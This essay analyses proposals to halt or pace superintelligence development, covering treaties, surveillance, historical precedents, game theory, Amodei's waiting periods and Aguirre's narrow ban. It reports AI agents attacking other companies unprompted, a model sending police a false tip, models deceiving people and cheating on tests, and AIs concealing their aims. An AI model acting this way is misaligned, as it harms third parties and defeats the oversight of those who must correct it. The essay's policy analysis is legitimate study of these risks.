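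Scher and colleagues admit that people could abuse a system that tracks researchers and concentrates chips in a few places. They think superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because a company that controlled one might give between one and ten people more power than anyone has ever had. They also note that the American government already keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is there. Few people would call either arrangement a police state. But the claim that superintelligence is the greater threat will persuade only those who think someone is likely to build it soon. Anyone who expects it to take a century would be weighing a certain increase in government power against a remote danger.

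Hodak's description is too strong for the first years of a halt, when inspectors would watch data centres and some thousands of specialists, not the general public. It becomes more plausible the longer the halt lasts, because ordinary computers will improve. How quickly it becomes plausible depends on the research ban. If money and talented people left the field, algorithms would improve more slowly than they do now, and the chips that inspectors need to monitor would remain rare for longer.

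The draft's governing structure is its weakest protection against tyranny. Two governments could agree between themselves to extend their powers over every other member. The chief administrator could also immediately change which research is legal and keep the change in force for thirty days without the Council's approval. A treaty that gave other countries a vote and researchers a court of appeal would be slower but easier to correct.

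### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom has argued that people might one day need extreme surveillance to survive, whatever happens with AI. In 2019 he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) and some grey (good and bad effects), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if people keep inventing things, they will eventually draw a black ball, which will very probably devastate civilisation unless governments have become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

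Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. Among millions of people, a few would have used one, and no government could have stopped them all in time. He imagined a society that prevents this by making everyone wear a collar with cameras and microphones, ironically named a "freedom tag". Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if someone seems to be doing something dangerous. Bostrom meant this as an example of what safety might require in such a world.

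Frontier AI still depends on thousands of expensive chips, which makes it more like real nuclear weapons than homemade ones. The hypothesis therefore gives advocates of a halt a reason to hurry. While the equipment is rare, inspectors can enforce a halt by monitoring buildings, but once a dangerous system can run on a laptop, they would have to monitor people.

Opponents of a halt can also use the vulnerable world hypothesis, since other technologies may be capable of destroying civilization and a well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from them. Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance that people would be dead or in steep decline within a century. He mainly feared engineered diseases and failing institutions. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a much lower estimate, about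 a one-in-thirty chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century.

Both figures count more against a permanent ban than against a short pause. If Ord's risk is spread evenly over the century, five extra years without superintelligence would carry a risk of about a sixth of a percentage point. With Alexander's 50 percent, the risk is about 3.4 percentage points, which includes decline as well as death. Alexander thought short, carefully designed pauses could be worthwhile.

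### Force that people can avoid

Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges that a ban depends on force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. Someone who pays their taxes knows they won't be arrested for not paying, but a bandit's victim has no such assurance. He wants an international ban on more capable AI to work like a tax law in a well-run country, with rules that everyone knows and penalties that hardly anyone suffers.

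He gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for its leaders. He wants the warning to be clear because vague ones have started wars. On one account, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he took British diplomats' polite language for weakness.

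Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning to argue against private violence. Attacking an AI company would frighten the public without making anyone safer. Other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the same discoveries, so only a rule that applies everywhere could work.

Predictable force is better than unpredictable force, but it isn't necessarily just. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, noting that a peasant may know exactly when the landlord will come for two-thirds of the harvest. The MIRI draft would also make some force harder to predict than he wants. It presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence. This rule is clear, but the chief administrator could change the limits overnight in an emergency. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, either great power could apparently block a finding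 against itself.

War is the most serious danger, because a large nuclear war could cause total collapse. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes didn't lead to a nuclear war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it acquired nuclear weapons, and attacking a data centre in Russia or China to enforce a halt would be more dangerous still.

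Nobody can therefore promise that a halt would leave the means of correction intact. Premise 4 has to be used in its weaker version, that a halt is less likely than superintelligence to destroy them. This seems true for someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 20 percent, because a treaty signed by all the nuclear powers would have to go wrong in several ways before it led to a nuclear war. It is doubtful for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, or if some nuclear powers rejected the ban and others tried to impose it on them.

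### The cost of forgone progress

Barnett compares pausing AI now with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but later progress depended on it. In simple economic models, AI that can replace human workers makes economies grow about ten times as fast. If so, AI would eventually account for nearly all growth, and stopping it would be like stopping technology in general.

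A reader answered that existing AI would keep spreading. Even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, the reader expected growth of more than 5 percent a year as companies used it to run robots. The reader also expected these robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030. Barnett was confident that robots wouldn't replace that much labour by then, with or without a pause. He added that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need, partly to train robots in computer simulations.

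The comparison with electricity works better as a warning against a long ban than against a pause. In 1880 hardly anyone had electric light, so a pause would have left almost everyone without it. More than a billion people already use AI, and companies could probably spend years learning to use the models they have, as factory owners did with electricity. Hendrycks would let AI companies keep selling access to those models and exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After several decades of a ban, however, people would lack inventions that nobody today can name, just as nobody in 1880 could have named the refrigerator and the computer.

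Delayed medical progress is the hardest loss to justify, because a patient who dies during a halt doesn't benefit when it ends. The five-year example showed how much a halt must reduce the danger to make up for these deaths. According to Constantin, Hendrycks argues that the leading laboratories other than Google do little for health, and that some have at most one person working on it. But the laboratories' own health work is a weak measure of what would be lost, since medical researchers elsewhere use the general-purpose models these companies sell.

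Scher and colleagues are too optimistic in hoping that their limits on research would do "negligible" damage outside AI. Their ban on better methods of making AI chips would probably slow improvements in other chips, because the same companies make both. Countries outside the treaty would also need permission under it to buy almost any modern chip, including those in phones. These losses count against a halt when people weigh its harms and benefits, but they do not count against premise 4, because they would not stop a society from changing its mind.

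### How earlier halts began and ended

Scientists and governments have stopped research or technology before, with very different results.

| What stopped | How it began | Who enforced it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | Leading biologists asked colleagues to stop in July 1974 | The scientists themselves | After seven months, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules |
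| Research that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government stopped paying for it in October 2014 | Government funders | In December 2017, when officials began reviewing projects one by one |
| Cloning to produce a baby | Governments acted after the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997 | National laws | It continues |
| Nuclear power in Germany | The government closed its oldest reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident | The government and parliament | It became permanent, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |
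| New nuclear plants in the United States | Costs rose and rules became stricter in the 1970s | Regulators and investors | Builders started again in 2013 |

The biologists of 1974 worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread disease. They wanted to resume their own work, and they only had to decide what precautions each kind of experiment needed. The rules they agreed on still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning genes for dangerous toxins. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

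The 2014 halt covered only research that the American government paid for, so scientists with other funding could continue. It stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted about half of them. A similar funding ban would do little to AI companies, which pay for their own research.

The German case worries opponents of an AI pause. The government announced a three-month stop, but many Germans had wanted to abandon nuclear power for years, and the country eventually did. Barnett thinks an AI pause would probably become permanent too, because people would add other reasons for keeping it, such as saving jobs. He also doubts that anyone could meet the conditions for ending it. If the fear is that an AI will hide its real aims, no inspection available today could prove that it isn't.

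Human cloning shows that a ban can last for decades without a world government. Countries passed their own laws, without international inspections, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. In the related field of gene editing, China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. But a cloned baby would bring little military or economic advantage, so governments had little reason to cheat.

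In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns for a pause, called the reasons for the ban boneheaded but welcomed it as proof that a government can stop AI. The ban does show that a government can act within days, but stopping one company from selling a finished product is much easier than stopping every country from training a new one.

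### Has blocking change gone badly?

These cases test Hanson's claim that places which blocked great changes usually suffered for it. Nuclear power gives the claim some support. In 1973 American officials forecast that it would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. Power companies burned more coal and gas instead, the kind of substitution Sunstein warned about. Even so, the American economy kept growing. The pause on recombinant DNA did no obvious lasting harm, and it is hard to name a country that has suffered because it banned human cloning. Five cases can't establish what happens on average, especially since people who discuss AI tend to choose famous ones, but they do show that a society can stop one technology and stay healthy.

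Hanson's argument also depends on rivals. China's Ming emperors ended their great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and Europeans later came to dominate the seas. A country that halts AI alone takes the same risk of being overtaken. A worldwide halt would remove that risk, but people would then have no example of what they were missing, whereas the Chinese could eventually see what European ships had achieved.

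He has a sharper objection to the kind of halt the 2025 Statement proposes. He says he knows of no committee that had the power to hold back a great change until it seemed good, and then allowed it. In his view, committees have kept refusing until outsiders forced the change through. Asilomar comes close to a counterexample, although its scientists delayed only some experiments in one field. Drug regulators are another, because they forbid every new medicine until its maker shows that it is safe and effective, and they approve dozens each year. But they can judge a medicine by how many patients recover in a trial of a few thousand. A committee on superintelligence has no accepted test, so it might refuse for decades even if its members wanted to say yes. Agreeing on a test before a halt begins would help prevent this.

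### When rival states would choose to stop

A halt could be harmless and still fail to reduce the danger. One problem for Premise 5 is that each country may want the others to stop while it carries on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to restrain other countries, one of those countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments have also cheated on treaties. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

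Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when stopping would be in a country's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both if it does. Let *C* be how bad the catastrophe is, measured against the benefit of winning safely. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

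$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)p-1$$

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and *σ* is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and who would get there. A second formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

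| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser shares some benefits, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first situation, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above 8.9 times, both pause even without a treaty. Between these values, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, and race otherwise. Most people would surely consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For leaders who share that view and accept the 15 percent risk estimate, the main obstacle is trust, which inspections could help build.

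The model has a fourth outcome when one state is well ahead. The leading state may pause out of fear of catastrophe, while the other races because it sees its only chance to catch up. An American pause could end this way if Chinese leaders worried less about losing control of AI than about losing to America.

A "pause" in this model is also much more attractive than a real halt, because it removes all the danger and still lets one of the two states get superintelligence safely. The model therefore describes careful development better than a prohibition, under which states might gain nothing for decades. Roussel and colleagues note that the model includes only two countries, though they expect cooperation to be harder with more, and that it leaves out elections, which can reward leaders for short-term gains.

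In the model, leaders' beliefs about the danger matter more than the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried, and cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. More recent evidence is mixed. The heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, but Parekh observed that the US and Chinese governments did not join them.

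### Pause to do what?

Even if the rivals stopped, they would still have to answer Dwarkesh Patel's question about what to do with the time. Hanson thinks they would learn little, because most of what people know about AI comes from using it. A pause could even increase the danger if careful developers stopped while careless ones caught up, or if companies kept collecting chips and used them all at once when the pause ended. The MIRI draft deals with stockpiling by letting the Council limit how many chips factories produce.

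Hendrycks would have companies use a pause to make their existing models more secure and help repair weaknesses in power grids and other essential systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50 percent chance of ending disastrously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's advice as pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and control are good enough to continue. Researchers would have plenty to do under either proposal, because today's models already break rules and researchers don't fully understand why.

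In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than that lead would last. Dario Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

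Another objection is that it is too early to pause. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Governments might use up their one chance at a halt before the public was ready to support it. Safety researchers would also get better evidence from more capable models. But nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a later halt would have to control how people use AI as well as how companies train it.

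Patel's question is hardest to answer for an American pause with no negotiations and no research plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a pause would gain about six months, which China might use to catch up. Lifland's version has a purpose even if it is just as short, because six months could be enough to find out whether China is willing to negotiate. If China agreed, researchers might get years to work on control, and premise 5 would then depend on how much they could learn from existing models.

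## Pacing, narrow bans and other partial measures

Governments are nowhere near agreeing to a worldwide halt, the largest measure proposed against superintelligence, and AI companies and lawmakers mostly discuss smaller ones. Some would slow frontier development, some would forbid a single kind of system, and some would strengthen whatever AI might damage. All of them are reforms, because a legislature could repeal them and try something else. Such measures can help with a danger to a whole society if each one reduces the harm, just as cutting a city's traffic by a tenth will probably reduce accidents. But a town that repairs nine of the ten holes in its dyke may still flood, and partial measures against AI may likewise fail if one remaining gap is enough to cause the disaster.

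### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

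Such an option is worth having even for people who hope never to use it. Inspectors can't check how much computing power a rival country is using unless someone has already worked out how. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that governments and companies that wait for an emergency before preparing to coordinate will either fail or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI endorsed the letter, but said only that the world may need to pace AI at some point.

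The July incident seems to have made the idea more respectable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said AI development might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

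### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the OpenAI agents had cooperated in attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed this in November with an outline for a law:

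- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would also test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.
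- The government could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a blunter bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Khanna would have to define "self-improving" carefully, because companies have used AI for years to filter training data and speed up calculations. A waiting period largely avoids this problem, although someone would still have to decide which models are much more capable than their predecessors.

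Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on developers' choices, and that the right ones can make it very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland replies that this would probably require an international agreement, because the necessary slowdown would outlast the American lead over China.

Anthropic has already delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, so that it behaves as people intend. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied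 by January. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent the day it announced the delay, which suggests investors didn't expect it to cost much.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The November plan partly addresses this concern because it would let governments overrule the companies. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for limits on the same day it did, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. But rules that suit the three largest companies could be bad for smaller ones, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rules would serve the public.

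### How much time the plan would gain

The AI Futures Project has a model of how quickly AI might automate its own development. Lifland used it to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
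| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. During a waiting period, researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only a little worse than the new one. But the wait recurs after every new AI model, so a 60-day rule can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

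Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his figures are. Even so, the estimates fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, falls especially far short.

The estimate of 2–3 days is also a poor measure of whether Anthropic's delay achieved its purpose. Using the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model could matter a great deal, even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date.

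### Aguirre's ban on one combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would rather ban one kind of AI than slow all of it. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence. He would bar systems that are strong in all three and let companies keep building tools that lack at least one.

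Aguirre's plan would let people keep AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does nothing else. They could also keep self-driving cars, which act by themselves but only on roads, and chatbots that only answer questions, which may cover every subject but leave people to decide what to do with the answers. To enforce the ban, Aguirre would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model, and make companies strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine the three properties. He suggests a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training, a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

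This proposal would let medical researchers keep their specialised tools, which answers much of the objection that a halt would cause deaths by delaying cures. It is also easier to explain to voters than a limit on computing power alone.

Its main weakness is that a tool can easily become an agent. A programmer can connect a general chatbot to a web browser and have it repeatedly choose its own next step. Companies already sell AI that works this way, so by late 2026 Aguirre's ban would remove or weaken some of their most valuable products as well as prevent future ones. The three properties also come in degrees, so regulators would have to decide how much of each to allow. And the ban wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, since a government could become just as independent of its citizens by relying on thousands of narrow tools.

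### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, recommend policies that would help whether or not the more alarming forecasts are right. They want governments to hire more technical experts, fund research on AI's risks, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. They also want better defenses where an attack would do damage. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whether the customer is a terrorist, a careless student or an AI.

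Like Aaron Wildavsky, they think variety makes a society safer. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because they expect such restrictions to fail eventually, and because concentration would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems and exposed to the same faults. Their position conflicts with that of pacing advocates, who think a handful of companies would be much easier to slow down than thousands.

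Resilience is worth building even if AI never becomes dangerous, since people already attack hospitals and power grids. It also makes local accidents less likely to spread. But it can't substitute for restraint if a superintelligence could defeat all the defences at once. In that case, it could at most make the system's early steps harder and give people more time to notice them. Altman's remark about letting society harden suggests using both policies, with pacing giving society time to build resilience.

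### Would 5 percent less research save anyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most partial restraint is futile. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he contrasts AI with causes in which a small success does a small amount of good. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air a century later. But shutting down 5 percent of AI research, he argues, wouldn't save 5 percent of the victims; it would only delay everyone's death slightly.

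Losing 5 percent of researchers would delay superintelligence by less than 5 percent, because researchers work in parallel and the speed of research doesn't rise in proportion to their number. For example, if superintelligence is ten years away and the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the loss would add only about three months.

Yudkowsky applies the same argument to bans that cover only some places. If a product endangers only the customers who choose it, he would usually let them decide. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or a country can make its own rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so a city's ban on data centres would not make its residents safer if Iceland still allowed them. He therefore thinks a ban has to apply everywhere.

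David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said calls to slow down were "very, very welcome" but didn't go far or fast enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*). He wants an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate.

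All three are right that delay alone does not reduce the danger. But their argument is much weaker if safety research advances during the delay, because the chance of disaster can then fall even though the project continues.

### What partial measures can still achieve

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, separates restraint from two other things that developers need: progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. He argues that slowing down is useful mainly because it gives people more time for the other two. Amodei thinks researchers can now use that time well. He says that studying AI models in 2023 to learn how to control powerful agents would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a great deal from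 current models because these can deceive people and cheat on tests.

By the arithmetic of the earlier five-year example, a 126-day delay would have to lower the risk only from 20 percent to about 19.7 percent to benefit people now alive. It might easily do that and still leave the risk far too high. Pacing can also be much stronger than Amodei's version. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal, published in July, to slow research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040.

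Small measures also give people practice. Lifland considers Anthropic's 14-day wait useful partly for this reason. An outside evaluator who learns how a company could hide a training run from its own inspectors will know what to look for when inspecting someone else. Amodei mentions a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Officials who have used it for small incidents may trust it more in a large one.

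More time between models could also help people learn from accidents before they build something stronger. In the Philadelphia case, it took two months for anyone to detect and report that a model had sent police a false tip. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic could have been using that model to build its successor for about six weeks before learning of the problem. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been just long enough for this fault, but perhaps too short for one that was harder to find. Häggström's fog analogy is a fair objection here, because driving more slowly helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. An AI that concealed its faults would make the danger hard to see however slowly its makers went.

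Finally, lawmakers can tighten a weak law. Amodei would let a qualified agency make the waiting period much longer. He also says that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Yudkowsky himself describes a partial measure that improved. He told politicians who wanted a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. The politicians later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations.

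### Do reforms lead to a halt or replace it?

Some advocates of a halt fear that modest reforms will make it harder to achieve. A company with evaluators in its offices and a published safety policy can tell the public that it has dealt with the problem. Mowshowitz has a related worry about what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. To lead that race, Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz thinks the better practices don't justify that added speed if even the best of them are still inadequate.

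Socialists have had much the same dispute. Eduard Bernstein thought gradual reforms could achieve socialism. Rosa Luxemburg replied in 1899 that a party that gave up on revolution would only reform capitalism.

Partial treaties have sometimes led quickly to stricter ones, but not always. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their production of the chemicals that did most damage to the ozone layer. Three years later, governments agreed to phase them out completely. The 1963 nuclear test ban forbade tests in the air, under water and in space, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments didn't agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

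Under the ozone treaty, chemical companies were developing substitutes, so they had less and less reason to resist a full ban. The test ban removed the radioactive fallout that had frightened ordinary people, and with it much of the public pressure. An AI law that mainly stopped embarrassing incidents might have the same effect, since companies could continue towards superintelligence under less public scrutiny. Rules that trained inspectors and encouraged narrow tools, as Aguirre's would, look more like the ozone treaty.

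Talk of pacing has not ended calls for a ban so far. Eleven days after Amodei's September essay, Bernie Sanders unveiled his bill to permanently ban superintelligence, while technology executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But more Americans want to slow AI than to stop it, so a government that slowed it a little might satisfy many of them.

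### Letting harm happen to win a ban

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask whether making AI safer could be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. A friend should refuse, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls. They apply this to AI with three assumptions: a serious failure, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain; more powerful systems will fail more disastrously; and safety measures will postpone the first failure until systems are more powerful. If these assumptions hold, people shouldn't provide the safety measures.

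They present this as a puzzle and discuss several possible solutions. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, or people might find ways to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. They doubt that either will be enough, because fallible people have to carry out every safety measure and preventing all disasters takes far more precision than causing one.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If the climber has a fair chance of reaching the top, chalk may save her life. The argument is also stronger against some safety measures than others. Training that makes a chatbot polite and useful resembles chalk, because it helps the company sell the chatbot and pay for a stronger one. A waiting period delays stronger systems, which is like keeping the climber near the ground for longer.

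According to Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein argue in a separate paper that preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely, because people who never see AI do harm will become complacent. On this argument, it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred object that this strategy would raise the chance of serious harm to real people for a benefit that might never come. They also doubt it would work. If an accident killed a few people, companies could call it a technical fault and promise to fix it. After a much larger accident, it might be too late for a ban. There might also be no warning if dangerous systems hid their aims. The July incident is a further reason to reject the strategy. Nobody had let it happen to help campaigners, yet it gave them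 a powerful example, so they can use accidents politically while doing their best to prevent them.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs. If AI put many people out of work quickly, they think, trade unions could lead an international movement against it, perhaps with support from small businesses that also stood to lose. Job losses are harder than accidents to dismiss as glitches. But the losses would have to be sudden, because if jobs disappeared gradually, workers might blame themselves or find new work. So in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

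Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this plan is ethically dubious, but defend it as less bad than allowing accidents, since most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines, partly because nearly everyone gains in the long run. That defence fits a factory owner better than a campaigner. An owner who lays people off to make goods more cheaply can still support help for them, but a campaigner would oppose that help because they need the workers to stay angry. Sterri and Skjelbred also suggest that some activists would speed up automation while others organised its victims. This might have to be secret, as they aren't sure it could work if the public found out. A ban won by deceiving people would hardly have the "strong public buy-in" required in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

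Mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tension between countries and increase the number of skilled people willing to help terrorists. A movement that cared mainly about jobs might also ban research on making AI safe, because safer systems would be easier to put to work.

The hardest problem is timing. Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to come before the most dangerous systems, because investors won't keep paying for AI development unless companies can sell what they have built. But the figures from Anthropic and Gallup show that in 2026 AI was taking over AI research much faster than ordinary work. Companies could therefore build dangerous systems before job losses were widespread enough to start the movement that was supposed to prevent this.
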